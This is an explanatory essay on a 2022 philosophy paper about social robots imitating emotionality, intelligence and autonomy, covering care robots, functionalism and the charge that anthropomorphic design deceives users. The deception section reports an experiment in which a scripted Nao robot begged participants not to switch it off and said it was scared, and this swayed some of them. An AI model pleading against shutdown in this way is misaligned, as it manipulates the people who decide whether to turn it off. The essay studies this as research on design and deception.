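# "Imitating the Human": Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen on Social Robots

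## The paper, its authors and the robots it discusses

"Imitating the Human. New Human–Machine Interactions in Social Robots" is a philosophy paper by Johanna Seifert, Orsolya Friedrich and Sebastian Schleidgen, published in 2022 in *NanoEthics*, a journal on new and emerging technologies (volume 16, issue 2, pages 181–192). It discusses social robots, which engineers build to interact with people through social signals such as speech, gaze, gesture and facial expression. People usually assume that two parties can relate to one another only if both have feelings, some intelligence and the ability to act on their own account. Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen ask what happens to our idea of relating if a machine imitates those qualities.

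In the abstract, which is available on the philosophy archive PhilArchive, the authors call the three qualities emotionality, intelligence and autonomy. They write that designers make robots behave as if they had these qualities so that the robots can establish intimate relationships with people. Imitation here means producing behaviour that looks like the exercise of a human capacity, whether or not the capacity is present. For example, a robot that turns its head when someone calls its name imitates attention.

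Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen are concerned with reciprocity, a relation in which each side responds to the other as someone with a point of view. Two friends have this relation, but a passenger and a ticket machine don't, even if the display wishes the passenger a pleasant journey. A social robot behaves much more like the friend than like the ticket machine. Someone who lives with one for years might come to think that friendly behaviour is all there is to friendship, or might notice what is missing and expect more of human friends. Either would be a change in our understanding of social interaction, a possibility raised in the paper's abstract. This is a separate question from whether robots make lonely people happier, because a robot could cheer up everyone in a care home and still alter what the residents mean by company.

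### The authors and their research group

The paper is part of the work of a philosophy chair at the FernUniversität in Hagen, a German distance-learning university. The chair specialises in medicine and technology, and its web page, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Philosophy IV*, lists the paper with several other publications by the same three people. The chair also has a research group on "The Phenomenon of Interaction in Human-Machine Interaction", which the German Research Foundation (DFG) has funded since 2019 through its Emmy Noether programme for independent groups led by junior researchers. The group was still active in March 2026, the date of a staff page for one of its research assistants, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Kristina Kliem* (2026).

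According to the DFG's project description, *Interaction in Human-Machine Interaction*, the group plans to study interaction through four kinds of medical technology: self-tracking devices, systems based on artificial intelligence, neurotechnologies (devices that connect with the brain or nervous system) and social robots. These technologies raise questions about who is in control, what relation a user has with a machine, and what the machine learns about the user. Ethicists tend to treat these questions separately, but the project's hypothesis is that they have a common basis in interaction, so a better account of interaction would help with all of them. In its statement of aims, FernUniversität in Hagen's *Human-Machine Interaction*, the group singles out medicine as a field of radical change and mentions an increasing intimacy, or even fusion, between patients and certain technologies.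 The intimate relationships mentioned in the abstract of "Imitating the Human" are an example of this intimacy.

The three authors have different research backgrounds. Seifert had written on media philosophy, including a 2019 article on the turn towards the study of practices in media and cultural studies. Friedrich has published on brain–computer interfaces and the ethics of neurotechnology. Schleidgen is a sociologist and philosopher, according to the IxTheo library record *Schleidgen, Sebastian*, and in 2011 joined a project at LMU Munich on the ethics of individualised health care. Schleidgen's publications listed on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, also deal with gene editing and with epistemic injustice, the wrong people suffer when others do not take them seriously as knowers.

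In the same year the three published another paper together, "On Humans and Machines", about neurotechnologies that use artificial intelligence. In it they questioned whether some traditional pictures of the human being still fit people who use such devices. These included *homo faber*, the human as a maker of tools, and the "deficient being", an animal so poorly equipped by nature that it depends on technology and culture to survive. They also considered the cyborg, which is part organism and part machine. "Imitating the Human" similarly examines a technology together with a concept of the human.

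### Social robots and their kinds

In *Joint Interaction and Mutual Understanding in Social Robotics*, Schleidgen and Friedrich (2022) discuss whether people and robots can properly be said to act together. They follow the usual division of social robots into human-like, animal-like and machine-like ones, which they take from Eleanor Sandry, a scholar of communication. Human-like robots have a face or body modelled on a person's, and roboticists call the most lifelike of them androids. Animal-like robots take the form of a pet or another animal. Machine-like robots look like machines, and Sandry calls them "overtly other".

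The division concerns appearance, and a robot does not need to look human to be social. A washing robot for a care home may have no face and still talk to the person in the bath. Schleidgen and Friedrich list the means by which social robots communicate: whole-body movement, the distance the robot keeps from a person, gesture, facial expression, gaze, head position, and voice, which may produce words or emotional sounds. Most of these need a body. The robotics paper *Why Robots Should Be Social* contrasts robots with computers and handheld devices, because a robot operates in the same physical space as the people it deals with and communicates through channels those people use with each other.

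The best-known animal-like robot in care is Paro, from Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology. It looks like a cuddly seal, moves its head in response to its name, and cries for petting. According to Scientific American's *Social Robots Play Nicely with Others*, it is meant to stimulate people with Alzheimer's disease and other patients in care facilities and to reduce their stress. Schleidgen and Friedrich's other example from elderly care is Pearl, a wheeled robot with a simple face. It reminded older people of things they had to do and guided them around the building.

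Kismet and Pepper appear in the same list as examples of nonverbal communication. Kismet is a robot head from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with movable eyes, eyebrows, ears and lips that form expressions. Pepper is a commercial robot with a head, arms and hands on a wheeled base. It counts as human-like, though its white plastic shell makes it impossible to mistake for a person. Geminoid is at the other extreme, an android that copies the appearance of a particular living person. Its builders use it to study the effects of human presence, so they need a machine that can seem like a person in the room.

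The list also includes Sony's robot dog AIBO, for emotional communication; KASPAR, for supporting people who have problems communicating; NAO, for education; and Leonardo, for experiments in shared attention and collaboration. The abstract's description of social robots as machines for establishing intimate relationships fits Paro and AIBO well, but fits a classroom robot or a laboratory android less well.

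Paro is also a slightly odd fit for the title "Imitating the Human", since it imitates a baby seal. But people and animals both want attention and like to be stroked, and Schleidgen and Friedrich treat human-like and animal-like robots together because people readily ascribe emotions, motives and intentions to both. In an interview for the Goethe-Institut's *Social Robotics Learning How to Live With Robots*, the philosopher Johanna Seibt calls social robots "a new kind of quasi-social agent" and says that researchers are still far from being able to assess the consequences of their widespread use.

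### Anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design

Anthropomorphism is the human tendency to attribute human traits to things that are not human, as when a driver pleads with a car to start. Zlotowski, Proudfoot and colleagues (2015), in *Anthropomorphism*, describe it as a tendency to see human-like shapes in the environment. Taken literally, this includes seeing a face in the clouds but excludes the driver, who sees nothing human in the car's shape. Schleidgen and Friedrich use a wider definition that also includes attributing human competencies and characteristics.

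In the research that Schleidgen and Friedrich review, people anthropomorphised robots with humanlike faces and voices. Certain features also led people to assume that a robot knew particular facts, had a certain character, or held attitudes towards people and objects. A robot may come to seem more like a human being the more someone interacts with it.

Anthropomorphic design is the practice of giving a robot features chosen to trigger this tendency. Roboticists have practical reasons for it, the most obvious being ease of use. Cynthia Breazeal, the roboticist who built Kismet, argues in *Designing Socially Intelligent Robots* that ordinary consumers want personal robots to be natural, intuitive partners they can talk to, work with and teach, and that such robots need social and emotional intelligence. People already know how to follow a glance or read a frown, so they don't have to learn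 new signals to interact with a robot that uses these.

Most adults respond to children with care and instruction. *Why Robots Should Be Social* tests whether a robot can elicit a similar response, on the hypothesis that it would then learn better from the people around it. Designers often give social robots a character for this purpose, because a character invites people to treat the machine as they would treat a person. The same study warns that designers must manage expectations carefully.

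Schleidgen and Friedrich also describe the hope that anthropomorphism makes people more willing to cooperate. A humanlike machine would prompt its user to anthropomorphise it, and the user would then work with it more or less as with a real person. People who hold this hope see anthropomorphism as a tool, while others see it as a cognitive mistake.

Kerstin Fischer, in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors*, offers a justification for social behavior in robots that doesn't depend on anyone believing that robots have feelings. Social cues, including emotional displays, help people coordinate. Many of these displays are conventional among humans too. A shop assistant's smile, for example, signals that customers can ask a question, whatever the assistant's mood. Fischer accepts that robots have no experience behind their displays, but concludes that a robot must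 still produce these signals if it is to work with people over a long period.

Most of social robotics tries to build human characteristics into robots. Some critics, including Sandry, doubt that engineers can do this at all and would prefer an account of how people and robots can work together as different kinds of thing. Others object that anthropomorphic design deceives the people who use the robots.

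### Why elderly care

In their abstract, Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen give elderly care as an example of where robots are meant to form intimate relationships with people. The choice partly reflects where such robots are used. Paro and Pearl were both designed for elderly care, and Scientific American notes that social robots are particularly appealing as a way to help a growing elderly population. One of its examples is Mabu, a robot from Catalia Health that reminds its users to take their medication, go for walks and ring their families.

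Care is also unusual because social behaviour can be part of the service itself. A robot receptionist's pleasant greeting helps a visitor find the right office, but a good sign might have worked just as well. Someone in a care home needs washing, medicine and a quick response after a fall, and also needs conversation, games and company. A robot that takes over some of the company is providing a relationship, or an imitation of one. To judge whether the robot does its job, a designer has to say what a relationship requires, which is the question the philosophers are asking.

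The example also suits the authors' field. The DFG project chose its technologies from medicine because interactions with machines there seemed likely to show what was new about them. The chair at the FernUniversität in Hagen held an event on artificial intelligence in care robotics in January 2022, with Arne Manzeschke of the Lutheran University of Applied Sciences in Nuremberg and Jochen Steil of the Technical University of Braunschweig. It held another panel on care robots in April 2023.

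### The order of the argument

Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen start from designers' aim of making robots behave intelligently, emotionally and autonomously so that people will form close relationships with them. People usually consider these same qualities necessary for reciprocal interaction between humans, so they are concerned that imitating them may affect how we understand social interaction in general. To examine this concern, they compare the technical operations by which social robots imitate human-like behaviour with the concepts of emotionality, intelligence and autonomy as people ordinarily apply them to each other.

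## Emotionality, intelligence and autonomy in robots and in people

Comparing a robot's technical operations with human qualities requires knowing what the robot's software does and what people mean by words such as "emotion". Schleidgen and Friedrich describe much of the engineering in their paper on joint interaction. In *Understanding Sophia* (2022), Thomas Fuchs, a psychiatrist and philosopher in Heidelberg, gives a detailed account of human feeling and understanding. Sophia is a humanoid robot that makes eye contact, tells jokes and displays about 60 emotional signals. Fuchs argues that a machine could never have feelings, which is a stronger claim than any in the abstract of "Imitating the Human".

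In an imaginary case, a resident of a care home tells a care robot that she misses her husband, who died two years ago. The robot lowers its head, says softly that it is sorry, and asks what he was like. A kind nurse might do exactly the same.

### Emotionality

According to Schleidgen and Friedrich, roboticists think that many social robots need to recognise and interpret affective signals (outward signs of emotion, such as a trembling voice), have an internal model of emotions, and communicate affective states. The care robot could do this in four steps.

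1. Sensing. A microphone records the resident's voice and a camera records her face. Software reduces the recordings to measurements, such as the pitch of the voice and the position of the corners of the mouth. The robot Pepper uses facial expressions, gestures and tone of voice in this way.
2. Classifying. A program that has learned from labelled examples compares the measurements with the patterns it has stored. It gives each emotion a probability, say 80 per cent for sadness and 15 per cent for tiredness.
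3. Updating the emotion model. These models usually follow a psychological theory. One well-known theory places emotions on a few scales, including one from unpleasant to pleasant, so the robot could store its "mood" as a number between −1 and 1. Suppose the mood was 0.4, the resident's sadness counts as −0.8, and the program takes the average. The new mood is −0.2.
4. Expressing. The program matches a mood of −0.2 with a lowered head, a slower voice and a suitable phrase.

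If the resident then falls silent and the program counts silence as 0, the mood goes to −0.1, then −0.05, and is soon back near neutral.

The robot's imitation of emotion begins with its mood number and lowered head, not with sensing and classifying. A robot can detect sadness without anyone supposing that it is sad, just as a vet can recognise pain in a dog without being in pain.

Fuchs points out that an emotion involves the whole organism, including the heart, breathing, gut, muscles and posture. More complex emotions, such as guilt and compassion, also grow out of a person's history. The resident's grief may spoil her appetite and make her leave the room when a certain song comes on, whereas the robot's mood number affects only its face and voice, for a minute or so.

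Grief differs from the robot's mood number in two ways. It has far more connections with the rest of a person's life than the number has with the rest of the robot, and it feels like something to the person who has it. Engineers could give the number more connections, for instance by letting it affect what the robot remembers. It is much less clear what they would have to add to make the robot feel anything. Fuchs argues that when Sophia says something makes her happy, nobody is there to be happy, and the words are as hollow as a parrot's.

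### Intelligence

Engineers install a language-processing module for conversation. Schleidgen and Friedrich distinguish modules that take strict turns from more dynamic ones that also use social signals and background information. Many researchers also want robots to work out what people believe and intend, but most of their methods predict intentions and actions statistically. In the example, software turns the resident's speech into text, identifies bereavement as the topic, and estimates that someone who mentions a dead husband probably wants to keep talking.

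*Expecting, understanding, relating, and interacting*, a study of what adults of different ages think about breakdowns in conversations with robots, reports that people expect a robot to know social norms, a person's current intention, and facts such as the names of relevant people. The robot should also be able to notice when it lacks some knowledge and deal with this openly. For example, a robot that didn't know the husband's name would do better to ask for it than to guess.

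For Fuchs, a suitable answer is only a consequence of understanding. When a friend asks for a hammer, the listener fits the words into what they know about hammers, grasps what the friend wants, and knows with their body how to pick up a hammer and hand it over. This brings a feeling of familiarity, which Fuchs considers the mark of understanding. The listener also realises that the friend is addressing them and wants them to understand.

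The feeling of understanding probably doesn't matter so much. Students often feel they have understood a lecture and discover in the exam that they haven't, and most people follow ordinary sentences without noticing any feeling. Fuchs has a better case when the subject is itself a feeling. A nurse who has lost someone, or feared losing someone, knows what the resident is talking about in a way the robot does not. If the resident had asked when lunch was, the nurse's advantage would have been much smaller. So part of the difference in intelligence comes from the difference in emotionality, and how large a part depends on the topic.

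Researchers who develop care robots use a less demanding concept. In *User requirements for an emotion-intelligent autonomous care robot in long-term care*, Harmsen, Adam and colleagues (2026) asked 57 people in the Netherlands, comprising people with dementia or intellectual disabilities, family caregivers and care professionals, what they wanted from a future robot. The researchers count a robot as intelligent if it responds sensibly to what happens around it and chooses its actions accordingly. They explained "emotion intelligence" to participants as the ability to detect a resident's emotional state and start a supportive action that fits it. The robot in the example meets this definition if it has classified the resident's mood correctly, but it would not meet Fuchs's definition however well it classified moods.

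### Autonomy

Harmsen and colleagues call a robot autonomous if it can operate and perform tasks without continuous human guidance. They described autonomy to their participants as the ability to make decisions independently. In the example, the robot could choose between asking another question, playing music and calling a nurse. Its program scores each action based on the resident's apparent mood, the time of day and what has helped before, and the robot carries out the action with the highest score without anyone steering it by remote control.

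In people, autonomy usually means self-government. An autonomous person acts for reasons she accepts as her own and can reconsider. A nurse who is scheduled to move on may decide that the schedule is wrong this evening and sit down with the resident. The robot may stay too, if staying scores highest, but its designers decided what the scores should reward. Fuchs similarly argues that designers installed the states behind learning robots' behaviour, and that whatever these robots learn later does not come from lived experience.

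However, nobody chooses their own genes or upbringing either, so the origin of a robot's goals cannot be the whole difference. A more plausible difference is that the nurse can examine her goals and give some of them up, while the robot in the example can only look for better ways to reach the goals it has. A robot with a different program might not have this limit.

Care homes don't want robots autonomous enough to decide to work somewhere else. Participants in the study by Harmsen and colleagues asked for an emergency shut-off, and some professionals also wanted remote control.

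Formosa (2021) argues in *Robot Autonomy vs. Human Autonomy* that social robots have strong potential to enhance human autonomy because they are physically present and have social capacities. For example, a robot could help the resident telephone an old friend of her husband's. But participants in the Dutch study also wanted robots to monitor residents and detect distress early. If the robot reported every sad remark to the staff, the resident could no longer choose who heard about her grief.

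### The argument in steps

The comparison can support the following argument:

1. People usually assume that reciprocal interaction requires emotionality, intelligence and autonomy on both sides.
2. In people, these qualities involve experience, understanding and the ability to act for reasons of one's own.
3. Social robots produce the corresponding behaviour by classifying, calculating and selecting, and these operations involve no experience, understanding or reasons of the robot's own.
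4. Social robots therefore imitate the three qualities without having them.
5. If the usual assumption about reciprocity is correct, the interaction between a person and a social robot is not reciprocal.

The assumption about reciprocity comes from the abstract on PhilArchive. The other steps are a reconstruction of how the paper's comparison could lead to a conclusion about robots.

Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen are also concerned about how we understand social interaction. Someone who accepted that the robot only calculates, but still thought of it as a companion in the full sense, would have to give up the assumption about reciprocity or change what they meant by "emotionality", "intelligence" and "autonomy". Fuchs (2021), in *Menschliche und künstliche Intelligenz*, describes a change of this sort, in which people increasingly see their machines as like themselves and also come to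 think of themselves as machine-like. For example, the resident's family might come to think that her grief, too, is just a low number that will return to normal.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the robot's operations involve no experience or understanding. The resident's grief is real, even though it doesn't appear in a description of her brain as cells that exchange electrical and chemical signals. So the absence of grief from a description of the robot's software doesn't show that the robot feels none. The argument needs a reason to think that the robot's operations, unlike the brain's, do not amount to experience or understanding.

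### The functionalist reply

Functionalists deny that there is such a reason in principle. On their view, a mental state is defined by how it relates to a system's inputs, other states and behavior, not by what the system is made of. A pocket calculator, for example, really adds, although it has no brain. If a robot had a state that did everything grief does, functionalists would say that the robot was grieving.

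Fuchs discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's version of this view. Dennett points out that a laptop running a chess program can beat you even though its processor knows nothing about chess. He thinks comprehension results from a great many competences piled on top of each other. Fuchs objects that this defines comprehension as good performance, and that it gives no reason to expect experience to arise from piling up competences. A refrigerator's thermostat already feeds information about its own state back into its operation, but nobody thinks the refrigerator feels too warm.

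The refrigerator is a good counterexample to the idea that feedback is enough for feeling. It works less well against Dennett, who is talking about vastly more complicated systems. A single nerve cell presumably doesn't feel too warm either. But Fuchs is right that Dennett needs to explain how complexity produces experience.

Functionalists can also be stricter than Fuchs suggests. They need not accept that a robot grieves just because it says the right words, since the role of grief includes its effects on memory, attention and motivation. The care robot's mood number falls far short of this standard. A functionalist can therefore agree with Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen that such a robot only imitates emotionality, and still think that a much better robot might do more than imitate it.

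The reply works well for many parts of intelligence, such as planning a route or remembering a name, because doing these things successfully is all that most people mean by them. It is harder to assess for autonomy, since philosophers disagree about whether examining one's own goals requires consciousness. It meets the most resistance on emotionality, because most people think the main thing about grief is how it feels and would not accept a list of its effects as a substitute.

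Some roboticists avoid the problem by using a less demanding account of recognition, the acknowledgement of another as an individual. In *Mutual Recognition in Human-Robot Interaction*, Brinck and Balkenius (2018) give a "deflationary account" and discuss how recognition appears in behaviour and what robots would gain from it. Fuchs rejects talk of mutual recognition here, because the robot has no awareness of the person in front of it. The two sides might well agree about everything the care robot does and still disagree about whether to call it recognition.

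### The living body

Fuchs argues that robots cannot feel because they are not alive. An animal has to keep its temperature, energy supply and much else within narrow limits, or it dies. Fuchs holds that feeling arises from this regulation. Through hunger, thirst, pleasure and displeasure, the animal feels the state of its whole organism, and all higher forms of consciousness build on these feelings. On this view, nothing matters to a robot because it has no life to maintain.

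Giving the robot a body does not solve the problem. Fuchs mentions a four-legged robot built by the roboticist Josh Bongard and colleagues. After losing a leg, it used a model of its own body to try out new movements and learned to walk on three. Fuchs argues that such a model cannot make the robot self-aware, because the robot would already need some awareness of itself to recognise the model as a model of itself, and another model would only raise the same problem.

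He also draws on the biological concept of autopoiesis, or self-production. An organism continually makes and replaces its own parts, using matter from its environment. Engineers make a robot's parts before assembling them, and afterwards the robot only needs to recharge its battery. In the example, the resident's body, unlike the robot's, is rebuilding itself while she talks about her husband.

Even if Fuchs is right about how feeling arises in animals, it might arise in other ways too. A functionalist could say that metabolism matters because it gives the animal something to lose and makes it respond to threats. Engineers might then build a robot that had to protect its energy supply and parts, with internal states that registered how well it was doing. Fuchs would answer that these states only simulate the concerns of a living being. The two sides disagree about whether life matters for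 what it does or for what it is, and neither has an experiment that would settle the question.

Fuchs also argues that we take other people's consciousness for granted because, like us, they were born, need food and sleep, and will die. We don't infer it from their clever answers. This is a good description of how a nurse sees a resident. It supports the claim that people have no comparable grounds for treating a robot as conscious, but it can't show that a robot isn't conscious, since people might fail to recognise an unfamiliar kind of mind.

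Xenobots, tiny biological robots that researchers make from living frog cells, are a borderline case between organisms and machines. In a chapter of *Die Philosophie der Bio-Robotik* (Tamborini 2024), Seifert and Friedrich ask how far they represent a new relationship between life and technology. Fuchs would allow that people can set up the conditions for life, but argues that whatever then organises and develops itself is no longer artificial. His argument therefore applies to machines of metal, plastic and software, and leaves open what engineers might one day do with living tissue.

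### How much depends on the robots of 2022

Some of the evidence from 2022 is out of date. Fuchs wrote then that artificial intelligence failed at questions that need common sense, such as where Peter's nose is when Peter is in New York, or what the letter M looks like upside down. It also had trouble with irony and metaphor. General-purpose language models now answer such questions easily and can discuss the resident's dead husband for hours, tactfully and with a memory of what the resident said earlier. Engineers also use such models to control robots.

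Advances in the models may not have reached the robots used in care homes. Harmsen and colleagues report that most studies of social robots for people with dementia or intellectual disabilities involve robots that staff operate or that follow a script, with little or no real-time emotion recognition. The reviews they cite describe autonomy and emotion recognition as hopes for the future. Harmsen and colleagues conducted their own interviews between June 2023 and July 2024, so participants were describing a robot they would like to have.

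Better models weaken any claim that robots can't hold an open conversation, use context, or choose sensible actions without a script. If the case against robotic intelligence consisted of such failures, most of it no longer holds. The case against robotic autonomy is also weaker, at least where it relied on robots needing an operator.

On whether robots have feelings, Fuchs argued that even if future systems passed every conversational test, they would lack experience because they would still not be alive. With Christoph Durt and Tom Froese, he has since applied this kind of criticism to systems such as ChatGPT, denying in *Against AI Understanding and Sentience* that large language models understand or feel. A kind reply to the resident is poor evidence against this view, because the model has learned from many human condolences and would produce a good one whether or not it felt anything.

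The new models do make the comparison harder to carry out. In the four-step robot, anyone who reads the program can find the mood number and see how little it does. A large neural network may turn the sound of the resident's voice into a spoken answer without a separate emotion model. Its designers did not write the intermediate steps, so researchers have to find out what operations produce the answer. A functionalist would want to know whether any of them plays the role of sadness. Fuchs would not need to look, because for him the lack of a living body already rules sadness out.

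## Anthropomorphism and the charge of deception

A care robot that has no feelings but acts as if it does may seem to deceive the people it looks after. But the concern in Seifert, Friedrich and Schleidgen's abstract doesn't depend on deception. A resident who knows that her robot feels nothing might still get used to company that never needs anything from her.

Schleidgen and Friedrich say more about deception in their paper on joint interaction, where they discuss the argument that anthropomorphic design presents robots as things with minds. On this view, users have the illusion of understanding those minds, and may expect the robot to understand them in return or to follow human social norms. They add that someone can make this argument without regarding anthropomorphism as a cognitive mistake in principle, because it is designs exploiting the tendency that mislead people. For example,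 a driver who pleads with her car isn't necessarily making a mistake, but a manufacturer would be misleading her if it built the car to sound hurt when she sold it.

They also describe anthropomorphism as a one-way relation. People project their own values, attitudes and abilities onto a robot, but this doesn't give the robot any understanding of them. Schleidgen and Friedrich conclude that it is morally important not to raise expectations of robots too high.

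### Turkle's criticism

Sherry Turkle, who has done ethnographic research on how children and older people live with social robots, is a prominent critic of them on this point. *Anthropomorphism in Human–Robot Co-evolution* (Damiano and Dumouchel, 2018) summarises Turkle's case before arguing against it. Turkle argues that social robots press our "Darwinian buttons", bringing out a child's urge to nurture or an older person's memories of past loves. Users tend to describe the resulting bond as mutual love and care. Turkle considers this an illusion, because "simulated feeling is never feeling, simulated love is never love", and wants to keep such machines out of human relationships altogether.

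The charge of deception has four premises:

1. The robot's design prompts people to attribute inner states, such as affection, to it.
2. The robot has no such states, so these people believe something false.
3. Someone is responsible for prompting the belief.
4. The false belief harms or wrongs the user.

If all four hold for a particular robot and user, someone has treated that user badly. Turkle's ban would be justified only if they held for nearly every robot and user.

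### How much the design contributes

Roboticists are fairly open about prompting people to attribute inner states. Carli warns that this might become a form of manipulation based on deception. *Emotion Attribution to a Non-Humanoid Robot in Different Social Situations* cites as forerunners two Disney animators who thought that portraying emotions gave their characters "the illusion of life".

Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018), in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching...*, tested whether a robot's plea could dissuade people from switching it off. Eighty-five people, nearly all of them students, spent about ten minutes with the humanoid robot Nao, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. Nao joked and talked about its own tastes with some participants and kept to the task with the others.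 The experimenter then told participants over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked. Nao begged about half of them not to and said that it was scared. Of the 43 people who heard the plea, 13 left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 who didn't.

The researchers assigned people to the conditions at random, so the plea very probably caused the difference. This supports the premise that design prompts people to attribute inner states to the robot, though perhaps not in all 13 cases. Some participants said Nao did not want to be switched off, or that they felt sorry for it. Others were curious whether it would keep talking, were afraid of doing something wrong, or simply said they had a choice.

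The joking had less predictable effects. It made no significant difference to how many people left the robot on. Among those who switched off a pleading Nao, people who had met the joking version hesitated for about 6 seconds on average, compared with about 14 seconds for those who had met the businesslike version. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that an emotional plea clashed with the impression of a task-focused machine. But hesitation times in the businesslike group varied greatly, and the averages exclude everyone who left the robot on.

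Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Three Responses to Anthropomorphism in Social Robotics*, objects that people will anthropomorphise robots even if nobody designs them to encourage it. How people do this also depends on their social background and on what others tell them about the robot, including its name and backstory. Damiano and Dumouchel add that people are inclined to interact socially with an object that coordinates its movements with theirs, even if it looks nothing like a human being. Removing a care robot's face might therefore do little to stop people anthropomorphising it. Design is rarely the only cause, but a designer who makes a robot plead for mercy can still expect more people to respond to it as if it were afraid.

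### Whether users believe it

Many people know that a robot is a machine and respond to it anyway. Damiano and Dumouchel build their defence of anthropomorphism on cases like this. A friend who lends you his jigsaw and warns you that it is "a bit temperamental" is telling you to be careful and gentle with it, and leaving you to find out how. He doesn't think the saw has moods. Someone who says that her computer crashes on purpose has noticed that she can no longer simply use it and must deal with what it does. On this view, anthropomorphism is mainly a tool for interacting with things and doesn't require a false belief about them.

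Damiano and Dumouchel extend the defence to emotion. They think Turkle relies on a picture inherited from Descartes, in which an emotion is a private event inside a person and its expression is genuine only if it matches that event. They prefer to see emotional expression as a way for two parties to influence each other and coordinate their actions. When a care robot lowers its head and the resident goes on talking about her husband, the gesture has worked as part of the exchange, whatever is or isn't happening inside the robot. In a later article, *Emotions in Relation* (2020), they accordingly replace the question whether machines can have emotions with the question whether robots can coordinate emotionally with people.

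Some evidence suggests that people can respond in this way without being mistaken. In interviews for *Great Expectations?*, eight participants expected social robots to imitate human emotions and only three expected them to have emotions of their own. Horstmann and colleagues also recount an experiment in which Christoph Bartneck and others repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience studies with a robot as the victim. The participants showed compassion for the robot and were uncomfortable, but all of them gave it the maximum electric shock, compared with 40 per cent in Milgram's corresponding experiment, where an actor pretended to be in pain. Some would probably have stopped if they had really believed that the robot was in agony.

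However, Damiano and Dumouchel concede that anthropomorphic responses often lead to beliefs about mental states, which may be false. Their jigsaw example works because both friends know that saws don't have moods. There is no such shared understanding when a robot says it has missed you, and the people who told Turkle that a robot loved them back don't seem to have been speaking figuratively, as the saw's owner was. Some users may be in between. Damiano and Dumouchel cite research in which people of all ages were reluctant to class social robots as either alive or not alive, a status Turkle calls "alive enough".

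A person with dementia may not know that Paro, the robot seal, is a machine, or may know it in the morning and not in the afternoon. Coeckelbergh compares the designer to a magician whose audience may be willing to suspend disbelief for a while. But someone who doesn't know she is watching a trick can't agree to it. Carers can't tell whether she knows by watching her stroke Paro, since people who know it is a machine stroke it too. They would have to find out what she thinks, perhaps more than once. If she believes Paro is a living animal, the defence that users know it is a machine doesn't apply to her.

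### Responsibility and Coeckelbergh's alternative

In the switch-off experiment, the researchers were clearly responsible. They wrote Nao's lines, and an experimenter in another room chose its responses while the participants thought they were testing a new algorithm. The researchers debriefed the participants afterwards. In a care home, responsibility is more spread out. One company builds the robot, another may supply the software, a nurse gives it a name, and a grandson tells the resident that it likes her. If the robot uses a large language model, it may produce a plea that nobody wrote.

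Coeckelbergh grants that designers can't fully control what a robot comes to mean to people. A gesture meant as friendly may strike someone as hostile. But he thinks designers should at least try to imagine such effects in advance, and that users and citizens share the responsibility. This seems right for the unscripted plea too. The company didn't write the plea, but it could have tested for it and decided whether to allow it.

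These claims about responsibility come from Coeckelbergh's wider view that robots are closely bound up with the people who make, name and use them. If a family gives its household robot a woman's name, for example, the robot both reflects and reinforces the expectation that women serve. Coeckelbergh rejects two views that overlook this connection. "Naïve instrumentalism" treats robots as mere tools and anthropomorphism as a bias for designers to exploit or avoid, while "uncritical posthumanism" welcomes robots into society as a new kind of other.

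Another of Coeckelbergh's examples is very close to the concern of "Imitating the Human". If a hospital introduces a robot to communicate with patients, this communication is no longer something that only human carers do, so the goal itself has changed. This could happen even if every patient knew exactly how the robot worked.

Coeckelbergh's relational view also covers parties that the debate about illusions tends to leave out, such as a company that uses a friendly robot to collect data or sell things. By his own account, the view doesn't settle whether roboticists should build anthropomorphic robots. It also doesn't replace the question about belief. A care home resident who saves Paro some of her fish is still mistaken about it, however deeply it is embedded in the life of the home.

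### Harm, wrong and misplaced trust

Turkle fears that people will turn away from human relationships and feel they are with someone when they are alone. bidt's *Potential and risks of social robots in care to alleviate loneliness* raises a similar worry about technology that supports people's withdrawal from social life. But this harm doesn't depend on a false belief. A man could know that his robot feels nothing and still prefer it to his daughter because it never disagrees with him.

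A false belief can also be harmless, or even pleasant. If a resident with dementia is calmer because she thinks the robot seal is alive, it is hard to say how the mistake harms her. The best answer is probably that deception can wrong people without making them feel worse. Care staff already face this problem when a resident asks for her dead husband and they consider telling her that he is at work. The lie may comfort her, but they still need a reason for telling it. The strength of that reason depends on what the truth would do to her and what she would have wanted.

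Damiano and Dumouchel object to treating every simulation as a fraud. They compare a robot that helps autistic children develop social skills with a sex robot that has a "rape option". If simulation is what makes a robot unethical, both robots are wrong for the same reason, and a defender of the sex robot can reply that the rape is only simulated and hurts nobody. Criticizing the simulation therefore misses what is objectionable about the sex robot. Damiano and Dumouchel propose a "synthetic ethics", in which researchers developing robots also run experiments on ethical questions, such as whether a robot brings people together or isolates them. Their argument is a strong objection to a blanket ban, but a critic can accept it and still apply the four premises to one robot at a time.

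Misplaced trust is a more specific harm, and a recent experiment with older adults bears on it. In *The Influence of Robot Facial Expression and Inclusion Behavior on Rapport*, Yueh, Lin and Lin (2026) recruited 53 people in Taiwan, 45 of them women, with an average age of about 71. Each played a turn-taking game for about 12 minutes with two small humanoid robots, in which every player picked who went next. One robot picked the participant about 75 per cent of the time, and the other about 25 per cent. The inclusive robot had a happy face and the other an unhappy one for 27 participants, and the faces were swapped for the other 26. Participants then rated their trust in each robot on a scale from 1 to 6.

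| Average trust | Robot often picked the participant | Robot seldom picked the participant |
|---|---|---|
| Happy face | 4.48 | 5.13 |
| Unhappy face | 4.55 | 4.66 |

Overall, participants trusted the happy robots slightly more, at 4.79 against 4.61. The difference comes from the robots that mostly left people out. Participants gave their highest trust ratings to a robot that smiled and ignored them, which suggests that a cheerful face can lead people to trust a robot more than its behaviour warrants. However, the 5.13 and the 4.66 come from different groups, and the group with the smiling, excluding robot had slightly higher robot acceptance scores at the start.

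The study by Yueh and colleagues supports the premise about design, since a drawn expression on a screen changed how people rated a machine. It gives weaker support to the premise about harm, because nobody relied on the robots for anything important. Trusting a smiling robot also doesn't require believing that it is happy. The researchers admitted only people with normal cognitive function, so the results don't show how someone with dementia would respond.

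### The expectations of human conversation

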